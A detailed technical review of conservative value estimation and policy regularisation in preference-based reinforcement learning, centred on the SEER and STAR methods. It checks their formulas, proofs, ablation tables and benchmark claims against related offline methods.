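A running cheetah almost never returns to exactly the same 17 numbers, so a graph of its experience would consist of separate chains. For continuous tasks, SEER and STAR therefore represent Q̂ with a neural network, which can generalise between similar states. They also replace the maximum with a softer operator. The version that fits their description is

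$$\mathcal{T}^\beta Q(s) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{a \sim D(\cdot|s)}\big[\exp(Q(s,a)/\beta)\big]$$

where D(·|s) is the distribution of stored actions in state s. This is a log-mean-exp: it exponentiates the values, averages them, and takes the logarithm. The exponential gives high values extra weight, and β controls how much. As β approaches 0 the result approaches the highest value among the stored actions, and as β grows it approaches their average.

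Both papers print a different formula, β log E[(1/β) exp(Q)], with the expectation over states and actions together. They state the same two limits for it, but it has neither. As β approaches 0 the printed expression goes to 0, and as β goes to infinity it eventually falls without limit. The 1/β probably belongs inside the exponential. The difference is large for a state with two equally common stored actions, worth 44 and 50:

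| β | Log-mean-exp | Printed formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49.9 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 49.3 | 49.3 |
| 6 | 47.7 | 285 |
| 60 | 47.1 | 2,713 |

Both papers set β to 6. With the printed formula, each look-ahead would multiply differences in value by about six, and training would diverge. The experiments worked, so the code presumably uses a different formula, and anyone reimplementing either method would need to check which operator uses the 6.

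If β = 6 applies to the log-mean-exp, the continuous version of Q̂ is more cautious than the discrete one. In the table, β = 6 gives a result much closer to the average of 47 than to the maximum of 50. The log-mean-exp also depends on how often the agent took each action. If the action worth 50 were only one in a hundred of the stored actions, the log-mean-exp would be 44.1, while the discrete update would still return 50. Many poor early actions in the replay memory can therefore keep Q̂ low even after the agent has found a better one.

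There is a practical difficulty as well. A stored transition records only one action in the next state, and the log-mean-exp of a single value is that value, whatever β is. One solution is to train a separate network V(s) to minimise the average over stored actions of

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\beta}\Big) - \frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\beta}$$

Setting the derivative with respect to V(s) to zero gives E[exp((Q − V)/β)] = 1, so V(s) equals the log-mean-exp. Because the network gives similar states similar values, it effectively averages over the actions taken in all of them. Extreme Q-learning (2023), one of the methods that Bai and colleagues cite for their operator, estimates V(s) this way.

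### A lower bound under the learned reward

Bai and colleagues prove the same theorem in both papers. It assumes a finite number of states and actions. Let Q* be the values that the ordinary update converges to and Q̂* those that the in-sample update converges to. Then

$$\hat Q^*(s,a) \le Q^*(s,a) \quad \text{for every state and action}$$

and the two are equal if the memory contains every action in every state.

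The proof first shows that the in-sample update is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two sets of values closer together. For example, if two tables of values differ by at most 10, their maxima over the same stored actions also differ by at most 10. The update multiplies these maxima by 0.99 and adds the same rewards to both, so the new tables differ by at most 9.9. Repeated updates shrink the difference toward zero, so the values converge to the same Q̂* from any starting point.

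To prove the bound, let M be the largest amount by which Q̂* exceeds Q*. When we subtract Q* from Q̂*, the rewards cancel, leaving 0.99 times the average difference between their maxima over next actions. Q̂* takes its maximum over fewer actions, so this difference is at most M. Therefore M ≤ 0.99M, which means M cannot be positive, so Q̂* never exceeds Q*. The same argument covers the log-mean-exp in a finite table, since it never exceeds the maximum over the same actions.

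A policy can be good without full coverage. Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove that if the memory contains an optimal trajectory, the policy that chooses the action with the highest Q̂* is optimal along that trajectory, even if other experience is missing.

The theorem gives little protection against errors in the learned reward, because both sets of values use that reward. A learned reward that is too high by the same amount at every step inflates Q̂ as much as the ordinary values. The in-sample maximum also favours whichever stored action the reward model overrates most. If the memory of Tien and colleagues' robot arm held a few spins, Q̂ would rate them as highly as the ordinary values would.

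Bai and colleagues call the actions in the replay memory "well-supported", meaning only that the agent has taken them and recorded the next state. With 100 labels, a judge has seen hardly any of these actions, so for most of them Q̂ still relies on the reward model's extrapolation, even though it uses real data on where they lead.

The theorem also compares Q̂* with the best achievable values, while overestimation usually means exceeding the return of the current policy. Q̂ can therefore be a lower bound on Q* and still exceed the current policy's return. For example, if the memory contains an action with a value of 50 and the policy now takes one with a value of 40, Q̂ is usefully higher than the policy's return.

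The proof also differs from the algorithm in that it uses the environment's true transition probabilities, while the algorithm estimates them from counts. For example, if an unrewarded action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise to a state worth 0, its true value is 0.99. If the agent has tried the action once and reached the better state, the estimated probability of reaching it is 1 and Q̂ is 9.9, ten times too high. Zhang and colleagues' proof that Q̂* never falls as the memory grows likewise requires that each action always has the same result. Sokoban and the simulated robots meet that condition, so the gap matters little in these experiments. It could matter on a physical robot with slipping wheels or noisy motors.

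Finally, the theorem applies only to finite tables after convergence. Unlike in a table, updating one value in a network also shifts the values of similar actions, so the contraction argument no longer applies. Even in a table, the bound can fail early in training because SEER starts each new edge at 0, which is too high for an action whose value under the learned reward is negative.

### Penalising unseen actions or never consulting them

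The in-sample update comes from offline reinforcement learning, where the agent has only a fixed dataset. Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, took a different approach. It keeps the ordinary look-ahead but penalises high values on actions that the policy prefers. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give its loss as

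$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_D\big[(Q(s,a) - \text{target})^2\big] + \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q(s,a)]\Big)$$

The first term fits the usual targets. The second lowers the values of actions the policy π would take and raises those of actions in the data, with a strength set by α. In a finite table, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$Q(s,a) = \text{target} - \alpha\Big(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_D(a|s)} - 1\Big)$$

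where π_D(a|s) is the share of the stored actions in state s that are a. With α = 1, an action that the policy takes 60% of the time but that makes up 20% of the data loses 2 points of value. At 5% of the data, it loses 11. For an action with no data the ratio is infinite, and only the network's shared weights limit the drop.

So the penalty also lowers the values of good actions that are merely rare in the data. Kim and Oh call this over-pessimism and cite several studies that found conservative Q-learning very sensitive to α. The discrete in-sample update has no such setting, and an action recorded once counts as much as one recorded a thousand times. But unlike a penalised critic, it assigns no values to unseen actions, so it can't rate any of them as promising.

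Implicit Q-learning, by Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2022), learns in-sample values with a lopsided squared error. If u is the target minus the current estimate, the loss is

$$L_\tau(u) = |\tau - \mathbf{1}(u<0)|\,u^2$$

The loss weights squared error by τ when the estimate is too low and by 1 − τ when it is too high. At τ = 0.5, the best estimate is the average of the stored values. As τ approaches 1, it approaches their maximum. For two equally common actions worth 44 and 50, τ = 0.9 gives 0.1 × 44 + 0.9 × 50 = 49.4. Like the log-mean-exp, this estimate depends on how common each action is. If only one in a hundred stored actions were the better one, it would drop to 44.5.

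Kim and Oh's own method, CPQL, lies between the ordinary and the in-sample look-ahead. It follows recorded runs for several steps instead of one, so the critic's targets depend less on the current policy and more on what happened. In effect, it values the next state as if the agent followed the recorded behaviour with probability λ and its own policy otherwise (this λ is unrelated to SEER's smoothing amount). In the opening example, where the recorded action was worth 0.5 and the policy's preferred action had a mistaken value of 3, λ = 0.7 gives the next state a value of 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.25, and the target is 1.24. CPQL still applies the penalty from conservative Q-learning, but a small α is usually enough. On datasets from a two-legged walker, its scores varied much less than those of conservative Q-learning as α went from 0.1 to 5.

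The scores below are averages over some of their tasks from D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. A score of 100 is roughly expert performance.

| Dataset | Conservative Q-learning | Implicit Q-learning | CPQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, random behaviour | 10.2 | 8.8 | 30.5 |
| Locomotion, replay memory of a half-trained agent | 72.0 | 70.9 | 86.9 |
| Locomotion, expert behaviour | 100.4 | 104.8 | 108.0 |
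| Large mazes | 15.4 | 43.6 | 44.1 |

The data in the second row is closest to the memory that SEER and STAR learn from, and penalising unseen actions worked almost exactly as well there as never evaluating them. In the large mazes, never evaluating them worked much better. The agent earns a reward there only near the goal, so its values depend on looking many steps ahead, and an error at any step can spread. Both older methods did badly on random data. An in-sample critic is limited to the actions in the data, and random behaviour contains few good ones.

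CPQL was among the best methods on 22 of 29 tasks, which suggests that a strict in-sample rule gives up some performance, at least offline. But Kim and Oh warn that multi-step updates can hurt performance on low-quality data, where one-step updates may be preferable. All these agents trained on the true reward, so the scores don't measure how well any of the three methods works with a learned reward.

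### In-sample values for an agent that explores

SEER and STAR use Q̂ online, where the memory keeps growing. CEER had already done this with its graph, and in 2024 Zhang and colleagues extended the approach to images and continuous control with EMIT. EMIT trains two critics on the same replay memory, one with the ordinary update and one with implicit Q-learning. A squared-error penalty pulls the ordinary critic towards Q̂. The gap between the critics also guides exploration, since it tends to be widest for actions the memory does not cover.

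Zhang and colleagues' most telling experiment revisits Fujimoto and colleagues' hopping-robot test, in which a passive agent learned badly from another agent's data. They let standard agents collect the data and trained a passive agent on it with in-sample updates. On most tasks, the passive agent did at least as well as the agent that collected the data. That supports the view that guesses about unseen actions caused much of the original failure, although the two experiments also used different algorithms.

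They compared EMIT with established methods on 20 Atari games and eight simulated robots, running each agent for 10 million steps on the games and 2 million on the robots. EMIT had the best average score on both sets and came first or within 10% of the best method on 19 of the 28 tasks. It also beat an agent that learned only Q̂ and had no exploration mechanism. In tests on the game Breakout and a simulated cheetah, removing the pull towards Q̂ reduced performance more than removing the exploration bonus. Training two critics roughly doubled the running time.

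EMIT's results show that a "conservative" value estimate can be higher than a critic's. On Breakout, an ordinary critic with a standard correction for overestimation still overestimated returns. On the cheetah, TD3's critics underestimated them, because taking the lower of two estimates overcorrected. Q̂ was much more accurate on both tasks, so on the cheetah it was higher than TD3's estimate. SEER and STAR also build on TD3 for continuous tasks, so staying close to Q̂ may sometimes raise an agent's value estimates.

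## Steering the policy toward the conservative values

SEER and STAR don't have the agent act on Q̂ directly. They turn Q̂ into a reference policy and penalise the trained policy for departing from it. The reference policy is a softmax, in which an action's probability grows exponentially with its conservative value:

$$\hat\pi(a|s) = \frac{\exp(\hat Q(s,a))}{Z(s)}$$

Z(s) is the sum of the exponentials, so the probabilities add up to 1. In tasks with discrete actions, the sum covers only actions the agent has taken in state s, and every untried action gets probability zero. If the agent has tried actions A and B, with conservative values of 3 and 1, the reference policy picks A 88% of the time.

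The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\hat\pi(a|s)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. If the ordinary critic swaps the two values, giving 1 to A and 3 to B, a softmax over them picks B 88% of the time, and the divergence is 1.52.

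In discrete tasks, this softmax over the ordinary critic Q_θ serves as the trained policy π. Bai and colleagues train the critic to minimise the average over stored transitions of

$$\big(Q_\theta(s,a) - y\big)^2 + \eta\, D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi), \qquad y = \hat r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_\theta(s',a')$$

where η sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, the penalty pushes the critic's value for A up and its value for B down by equal amounts.

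The penalty therefore corrects the ranking of tried actions but not the level of their values. If the critic gave A and B values of 13 and 11, both would be 10 above Q̂, but the penalty would be zero because a softmax depends only on differences. The squared-error penalty in EMIT, from Zhang and colleagues, would correct the level too. The penalty also leaves out untried actions, while the maximum in y still includes them. If the memory holds only one action for a state, as it often may in Sokoban, both policies give that action probability 1 and the penalty is zero.

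### Continuous actions

For a robot such as the cheetah, the policy is a separate network, and another network supplies Q̂. The policy should maximise the average over stored states of

$$J = Q_\theta(s,\pi(s)) - \eta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\hat\pi(\cdot|s)\big)$$

Both papers print a plus sign before the penalty. In an objective to be maximised, that would reward the policy for moving away from the reference policy, so the penalty has to be subtracted. (STAR's pseudocode has another slip: it points the policy update to the plain TD3 objective, which has no penalty.)

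Substituting the reference policy into the divergence gives

$$-\eta\, D_{KL} = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\hat Q(s,a)\big] + \eta\, H(\pi) - \eta \log Z(s)$$

H(π) is the entropy, which measures how spread out the policy's actions are. Z(s) doesn't depend on the policy. TD3's policy outputs a single action, and the divergence between a single point and a smooth distribution is infinite, so the formula only makes sense with some noise around that action. If the width of the noise is fixed, the entropy is constant too. For narrow noise, this leaves

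$$J \approx Q_\theta(s,\pi(s)) + \eta\,\hat Q(s,\pi(s)) + \text{constant}$$

In effect, the policy maximizes a weighted sum of two critics' values. Suppose an action is a single number. The ordinary critic's values peak at 0.8, which the agent has never tried, and the conservative values peak at 0.2, near the stored actions. If both peaks are parabolas of the same width, the policy settles at 0.29 when η is 6 and at 0.75 when η is 0.1.

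SEER reports a weight of η = 6, and STAR reports η = 0.1. The conservative network has six-sevenths of the total weight at 6 and one-eleventh at 0.1. The two values may be for different kinds of task, since SEER's published settings describe a convolutional network, which suits puzzle grids, while STAR's describe a fully connected one, which suits robots. In the discrete loss, η weighs the penalty against a squared error, so the same value has a different meaning there.

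The sum uses the conservative value of the policy's own action, which the agent may never have taken. The recursion that trains Q̂ never uses the values of untried actions, so errors in those values don't spread to other states. But the network still outputs a value for such an action, and if that value is high, the policy moves towards it. Unlike the discrete reference policy, the continuous one doesn't rule out untried actions, so the restriction to seen actions is only indirect. An untried action that both networks overestimate will still look best, and the networks probably share some errors because they use the same learned reward and replay memory.

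An offline agent can't correct such mistakes by trying the action, so for their offline experiments Bai and colleagues extract the policy by advantage-weighted regression. This is imitation of the stored actions, with more weight on the better ones. The policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[\exp\!\Big(\frac{\hat Q(s,a) - V(s)}{T}\Big)\log \pi(a|s)\Big]$$

where V(s) is the value of the state and the temperature T controls how strongly the weights favour good actions. If a state is worth 47 and its two equally common stored actions are worth 48 and 46, the weights at T = 1 are 2.72 and 0.37, and the policy learns to take the better action 88% of the time. No step requires the value of an untried action. The offline results in both papers are therefore evidence about Q̂ and label smoothing, but not about the KL penalty.

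### Measuring the overestimation

To check the accuracy of the values, Bai and colleagues tracked the average value estimate over 10,000 states while agents learned to make the cheetah run. They compared it with the average discounted return that the current policy earned under the true reward. STAR's estimates were 7% too high, compared with 32% for SURF and 25% for Meta-Reward-Net.

In continuous tasks the penalty directly changes only the policy, but it can still make the critic more accurate. TD3's target for the critic includes the estimated value of the policy's next action, and that estimate is less likely to be wrong when the policy stays near familiar actions.

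The measurement doesn't isolate this effect, because the critics learn from the learned reward while the "true" value uses the true reward. The difference between them is the sum of two errors:

$$Q_\theta - Q^\pi_r = \underbrace{(Q_\theta - Q^\pi_{\hat r})}_{\text{critic's error}} + \underbrace{(Q^\pi_{\hat r} - Q^\pi_r)}_{\text{effect of the learned reward}}$$

The penalty targets the critic's error. The learned reward can have a large effect on action values even when the reward model ranks everything correctly, because the reward's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 0.1 to every learned reward adds 10 to every action value, which is a 20% overestimate for a cheetah whose true value is 50. Label smoothing, which only STAR uses among the three methods, also changes the scale of the learned reward.

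The algorithms also differ. SURF and Meta-Reward-Net build on SAC, whose critic includes a bonus for random behaviour that the measured return leaves out. A cleaner test would run STAR with and without the penalty and measure each policy's return under its own learned reward.

Some evidence suggests that the learned reward accounts for much of the overestimation. When Zhang and colleagues trained TD3 on a simulated cheetah with the true reward, its critics underestimated returns. SAC, like TD3, uses the lower of two critics' estimates, so it would probably underestimate returns too.

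### What caution costs

An agent that stays close to stored behaviour can take longer to find better actions. Suppose the ordinary critic in the one-number example was right that 0.8 is the best action. With η at 6, the agent acts near 0.29. If its exploration noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, an action of 0.8 is five standard deviations away, so the agent will almost never try it. With η at 0.1, the agent acts at 0.75 and soon discovers that 0.8 is better.

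The delay need not be permanent. If actions slightly above 0.29 turn out better, the agent stores them, the peak of Q̂ moves up, and the policy follows in small steps. Small steps fail when worse actions lie between the current behaviour and the best one, as they might for a robot that has to give up a stable shuffle to learn to run.

The quality of the reference policy also depends on the memory it draws on. Varied early exploration widens the memory's coverage, but it also makes Q̂ more likely to assign high values to actions that the reward model overrates.

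*In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this problem for offline agents. Offline learning can stitch parts of different recorded runs into a path that no single run followed. If the reward model overrates some steps, the agent builds its path from them, and the paper argues that this undermines the offline algorithm's pessimism. The in-sample maximum in Q̂ allows the same kind of stitching. The paper's method, DTR, counters it by also favouring recorded runs with a high total return.

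### Other ways to be cautious with a learned reward

A hard limit on actions is the simplest alternative to a penalty. In *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions*, Xu, Suresh and colleagues (2024) first train a network to imitate the recorded behaviour. Their method, PRC, then limits the agent to actions within a fixed distance r of the imitated one in each dimension. If the imitated action is 0.3 and r is 0.2, the agent can choose only between 0.1 and 0.5, even if 0.8 has a higher estimated value.

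PRC's scores on nine D4RL datasets of simulated robots added up to 669.6, compared with 530.2 for a KL penalty and 521.3 for no restriction. Implicit Q-learning scored 587.4 with the same learned reward and 730.5 with the true one. The return under the learned reward and the true return rose and fell together during PRC's training, but sometimes moved in opposite directions with the KL penalty or no restriction.

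The poor result for the KL penalty is weak evidence about SEER and STAR, because Xu and colleagues' penalty pulls the policy towards average recorded behaviour, while the penalty in SEER and STAR pulls it towards the recorded actions with the highest conservative values. PRC's results also come from favourable conditions. Labels were plentiful, with a million labelled pairs in each dataset, and each score is for the best policy seen during training, which one can identify only with the true reward. PRC also isn't fully offline, since the agent practises in the environment after the reward model is finished.

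The box can also be in the wrong place. If half the recorded runs steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, the imitated action may fall in between, and a small box around it would exclude both good options.

PRC limits the actions but treats the learned reward as accurate. OPRIDE, a method from Yang and colleagues, allows for errors in the reward by lowering the discount factor where value estimates disagree. In the published settings, it trains two value functions and lowers the factor from 0.99 to 0.7 for the 30% of state-action pairs in each batch on which the two functions differ most. If the reward is 0.5 and the next state is worth 50, the target falls from 50 to 35.5. The lower factor is conservative only when values are positive, because it would raise the target if the next state were worth −50.

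Discounting too many pairs can lower OPRIDE's scores. On the task of picking objects from a bin, it scored 71.4 when it discounted 10% of the pairs, 93.3 at 30% and 73.2 at 50%. Turning off a tap followed the same pattern, with scores of 56.8, 73.1 and 57.6. On a button-pressing task, however, going from 30% to 50% made no difference.

OPRIDE also chooses which clips to compare, and this raised scores more than the discount did. It picks the pair for which the two value functions differ most on how much better one clip is than the other. Over the seven robot-arm tasks mentioned earlier, the variable discount alone raised the average score from 45.8 to 58.1, and adding the choice of comparisons raised it to 83.5.

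Yang and colleagues also report that penalising the discount factor works far better than penalising the reward, but their comparison is uneven. The reward penalty's scores are identical to those of an earlier method with random comparisons, while the discount penalty's scores come from OPRIDE with the comparisons it selects. When both use random comparisons, the discount penalty still does better, but by much less, averaging 58.1 against 46.6 for the reward penalty.

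Another experiment in the paper suggests that ten labels can be worse than none. On six of seven tasks, an offline agent with a constant reward of zero scored higher than Preference Transformer did with ten labels. On the pushing task, it scored 57.5 and Preference Transformer scored 16.7. Without a reward to follow, a cautious offline algorithm should just imitate the data, which can work fairly well, while a bad learned reward draws it away from the data. But the paper gives plain imitation a score of only 1.2 on pushing, which is hard to reconcile with 57.5, so these numbers call for some caution.

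Model-based conservative planning (MCP) builds doubt about the reward into training itself. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Toward Conservative Planning from Human-AI Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, fit a reward model r̂ and a model P̂ of how actions change the state. They then train the policy against the least favourable models that stay close to these two:

$$\max_\pi \min_{r,\,P}\; J(\pi; r, P) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r] + \lambda_1 E_1(r) + \lambda_2 E_2(P)$$

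J is the policy's expected reward under the models r and P. The next term subtracts the reward of reference behaviour, usually the recorded data, so a constant added to every reward cancels out. E₁ measures how much r and r̂ differ on the reward gaps within the labelled pairs, and E₂ measures how much P and P̂ differ on the recorded transitions.

This should help in cases like Tien and colleagues' spinning robot arm. The labelled clips differ only slightly in joint speed, so removing the reward model's small bonus for speed would hardly change E₁. But it would greatly reduce J for a policy that spins very fast. The minimisation would therefore remove the bonus, and the policy would earn no extra reward by spinning.

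Wang and Zhou prove that, with enough data, MCP's policy does nearly as well as any policy whose behaviour the data cover. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of labelled pairs. The proof assumes that the true reward and dynamics are among the models considered. The bound on the shortfall also depends on how far the policies produced during training stray from the data, so data that cover one good policy may not be enough to make the bound small.

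They tested MCP on eight robot-arm datasets with human labels. Averaged over tasks with 500 and 1,000 labels, it had the best rank, 2.25, ahead of 2.81 for APPO, an earlier model-based method, and 2.88 for standard offline training on a plain reward model. The success rates with 500 labels, in percent, are less favourable:

| Task | Plain reward model | APPO | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press button from above | 10.1 | 53.5 | 56.0 |
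| Press button from above, with wall | 0.3 | 64.3 | 64.5 |
| Close box | 29.1 | 18.2 | 7.2 |
| Sweep | 87.0 | 26.8 | 11.5 |
| Sweep into hole | 28.4 | 24.1 | 33.1 |
| Turn dial | 61.4 | 81.0 | 38.7 |
| Open drawer | 98.0 | 87.7 | 98.7 |
| Pull lever | 79.3 | 75.8 | 80.3 |
| Average | 49.2 | 53.9 | 48.7 |

MCP comes first on five of the eight tasks, often by a small margin, but its average success rate is slightly below that of the plain reward model. On the two button tasks, the plain reward model almost always fails, while MCP succeeds more than half the time. On the sweeping task the results are reversed, and doubling the labels to 1,000 raises MCP's success rate only to 20.8%, compared with 87.5% for the plain reward model.

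Tuning may explain some of this. With 1,000 labels, raising λ₁ from 1 to 10 lowered MCP's success at opening the drawer from 99% to 86%, and raising λ₂ from 0.03 to 1 lowered it to 80%. A larger λ keeps the least favourable models closer to the fitted ones, so in these tests the agent did worse when it was less cautious.

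## How many labels the methods save in experiments

"Feedback efficiency" can mean that a method scores higher than its rivals with the same number of labels, or that it reaches the same score with fewer labels. Testing the second claim requires runs at several label budgets. Hu and colleagues' cheetah results support both claims. With 60 labels, QPA scored 529 and PEBBLE 301, a 76% lead for QPA. PEBBLE needed 100 labels to reach 521, so QPA saved about 40% of the labels at that level. Where extra labels raise scores quickly, a big lead in score may mean only a modest saving in labels.

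Most of the evidence for SEER and STAR concerns scores at a fixed budget.

### Scores at a fixed budget

For STAR's main online tests, Bai and colleagues used three locomotion tasks and three tasks from Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm problems. The locomotion tasks were running as a cheetah, walking on two legs and walking on four legs. In the Meta-World tasks, the robot arm had to press a button, open a window or sweep an object into a hole. They ran each method five times per task, with 100 to 4,000 labels from the scripted teacher. The scores below are fractions of what SAC achieved with the true reward.

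| | PEBBLE | SURF | Meta-Reward-Net | STAR | STAR's lead over Meta-Reward-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 0.704 | 0.550 | 0.781 | 0.881 | 12.8% |
| Robot arm | 0.358 | 0.309 | 0.614 | 1.000 | 62.9% |
| Average | 0.531 | 0.430 | 0.698 | 0.941 | 34.8% |

The 34.8% lead in the last row is the paper's main result, and about four fifths of it comes from the three robot-arm tasks. On locomotion, STAR still beats the best earlier method, but by much less.

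A score of 1.000 on the robot-arm tasks means only that STAR matched SAC on average. In a separate experiment on the same tasks, STAR opened the window 65% of the time and swept the object into the hole 81% of the time. SAC must therefore have failed fairly often too, at least on some tasks, and dividing by a low SAC score magnifies differences between methods. The averages also have no measure of spread. The shaded bands on the learning curves are 78% confidence intervals, which are much narrower than the usual 95% intervals.

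The baselines may also have performed below their best. SURF did worse than PEBBLE in both groups of tasks, whereas Park and colleagues had found it clearly better with few labels. Bai and colleagues gave every method the same networks, learning rate and batch size, which is fair in one sense but may suit some methods better than others. This is less of a worry for Meta-Reward-Net, since Bai co-authored it.

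The STAR paper discusses QPA but leaves it out of the comparison. With 100 labels on the running cheetah, STAR scored 713.5, while QPA had scored 653 in Hu and colleagues' tests. The two experiments don't share a reference score, though. Bai and colleagues say STAR reached 96% of the best performance on this task. If they mean SAC's performance, SAC scored about 743 in their tests, compared with 812 in Hu and colleagues'. Relative to 812, STAR would be at 88% and QPA at 80%.

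SEER's higher scores, if they hold up, require little extra computing time. On the cheetah task, Bai and colleagues trained PEBBLE in 3.23 hours and SEER in 3.31, an increase of 2.5%. Meta-Reward-Net took 3.42 hours and SURF 3.83.

### What each remedy contributes

Besides having the two remedies, STAR differs from the methods it is compared with because it builds on TD3 and they build on SAC. Removing the remedies from STAR itself is therefore a better test, and Bai and colleagues did this on three tasks. The last column below is the score with neither remedy plus the gain from each remedy alone.

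| Task | Neither | Smoothing only | Policy regularisation only | Both | Expected if the gains add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah running, return | 491.5 | 579.7 | 609.2 | 713.5 | 697.4 |
| Opening a window, success | 10.0% | 41.2% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 81.2% |
| Sweeping into a hole, success | 41.6% | 51.4% | 59.7% | 81.2% | 69.5% |

Smoothing and policy regularisation each help on all three tasks, with or without the other, and policy regularisation helps more on each. On the sweeping task, which had 4,000 labels, smoothing alone added about ten points and policy regularisation alone about eighteen.

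Each of the two remedies still adds something when the other is present, and in that sense Bai and colleagues are right to call them complementary, but the table doesn't show that they reinforce each other. Their combined gain was slightly larger than the sum of their separate gains on the cheetah task, clearly larger on the sweeping task and clearly smaller on the window task. With five runs per task and no reported spread, simple addition fits the results about as well as any other explanation.

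There is also a problem with the cheetah row. For SEER, Bai and colleagues had published cheetah scores for several weights η on the policy penalty:

| Weight η | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 542.1 | 579.7 | 697.3 | 710.7 | 713.5 |

Two of these scores also appear in STAR's ablation, with different descriptions. SEER's score of 713.5 at a weight of 10 is listed there as the score of the full STAR method, and its score of 579.7 at a weight of 0.1 is listed as the score of STAR without policy regularisation. If the SEER table is right, the cheetah score without policy regularisation should be 542.1. Smoothing alone would then add 51 points instead of 88, and the gain from both remedies together would exceed the sum of their separate gains by 54 points instead of 16.

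STAR's published weight of 0.1 also looks doubtful, because it gave SEER only a small improvement in the SEER table. A weight between 1 and 10 is probably a better starting point for reimplementing STAR for the cheetah.

Surprisingly, scores hardly change over that range. At a weight of 10, the conservative values have ten times as much influence on the policy as the ordinary critic, yet the added caution doesn't seem to lower the cheetah's score. The ordinary critic may contribute little to the choice of action on this task. Training a policy on the conservative values alone would test that, but neither paper includes such a run.

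### Tests that vary the number of labels

To test STAR, Bai and colleagues trained every method on two-legged walking with 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 labels. All methods improved with more labels, and STAR performed best at every label count. To test SEER, Bai and colleagues used the easiest Sokoban puzzle, a 5 × 5 room with one box, with 50, 100, 300 and 500 labels. SEER improved steadily as the number of labels increased and came close to SAC's performance with enough labels.

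Both papers present these results only as curves and don't estimate how many labels are saved. Since STAR led at 1,000 labels and every method improves with more labels, STAR presumably needs fewer than 1,000 to match a rival that has 1,000, but the saving could be 50 labels or 800.

Bai and colleagues also tested only one label budget on the sweeping task, where savings would matter most. At three to five seconds per comparison, its 4,000 labels would take a person between three and six hours, while the largest budget for two-legged walking would take between 50 and 83 minutes.

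Comparing papers suggests a much bigger saving on the cheetah. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, PEBBLE matched SAC using 1,400 labels, while STAR reached 96% of the best performance with 100. These results don't establish a fourteenfold reduction, because Lee and colleagues chose 1,400 in advance rather than looking for the smallest number that would work. The two papers also used different training settings, and 96% is not quite a match.

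CraftEnv is a simulated building site where a small vehicle moves blocks and ramps to build structures. On one task, building a strip-shaped structure, SEER overtook PEBBLE's average performance with "only 30% of the total samples". These samples are simulator steps, not labels, and both methods had the same budget of 1,000 labels.

Whether SEER also used fewer labels by that point depends on when the teacher gave them. It would have used about 300 if the labels were spread evenly over training, but all 1,000 if they all came early. The published settings include a labelling session every 2,000 steps but don't give the number of labels in each. In the SEER paper, Bai and colleagues took the result as evidence of reduced feedback. In the STAR paper, they describe it more accurately as sample efficiency, but still claim a substantial reduction in feedback in the same paragraph.

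### Offline tests with human labels

The offline experiments used human comparisons from the earlier Preference Transformer study. An annotator who knew the task watched pairs of three-second clips and could label a pair as a tie. The agents learned from fixed datasets with 100 to 1,000 of these labels each.

The experiments used three groups of four datasets. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze. The locomotion datasets involve a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. In Robosuite, a robot arm lifts a cube or moves a can to a bin. The table shows Bai and colleagues' average scores. IPL learns action values from the comparisons without a separate reward model. The last column shows implicit Q-learning with the true reward.

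| | Plain reward model | Preference Transformer | IPL | DTR | STAR | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 20.16 | 49.35 | 16.72 | 55.85 | 58.67 | 58.79 |
| Locomotion | 62.43 | 83.72 | 79.13 | 88.66 | 91.52 | 84.37 |
| Robosuite | 72.81 | 74.66 | 79.3 | 74.26 | 77.0 | 78.56 |

STAR outperforms DTR, the strongest baseline on both the AntMaze and locomotion datasets, by 5.0% on AntMaze and 3.2% on locomotion, or 3.9% overall. Its overall lead over Preference Transformer is 12.9%. Bai and colleagues report an average improvement of 29.7% over the state of the art on these datasets, but the table doesn't support that figure. IPL ranks first on Robosuite.

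Even STAR's small lead over DTR is uncertain, because the standard deviations are larger than the gaps between the scores. On the medium-sized maze with hand-picked goals, STAR scored 69.0 (standard deviation 15.0) and DTR scored 67.1 (4.2). On one of the large mazes, STAR scored 48.0 (16.0) and DTR scored 47.1 (12.3).

It isn't clear what these standard deviations measure, either. Bai and colleagues had already published identical scores for SEER. The SEER paper describes them as averages over 15 runs, and the STAR paper as averages over 15 episodes. The spread across 15 training runs would measure how reliably the method works, while 15 episodes might all come from a single trained policy. In either case, both papers report the same offline results, so STAR's scores do not independently replicate SEER's.

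The scores suggest that, without the KL penalty, conservative value estimates and smoothed labels work with real human answers, including on large mazes, where the plain reward model mostly fails.

### Benchmarks that forgive a wrong reward

On the locomotion datasets, STAR scored higher with a few hundred human labels than implicit Q-learning did with the true reward. The labels can hardly carry more information about the task than the true reward, so the difference probably comes from the offline algorithm or chance. The result also casts doubt on how much the reward matters on these datasets.

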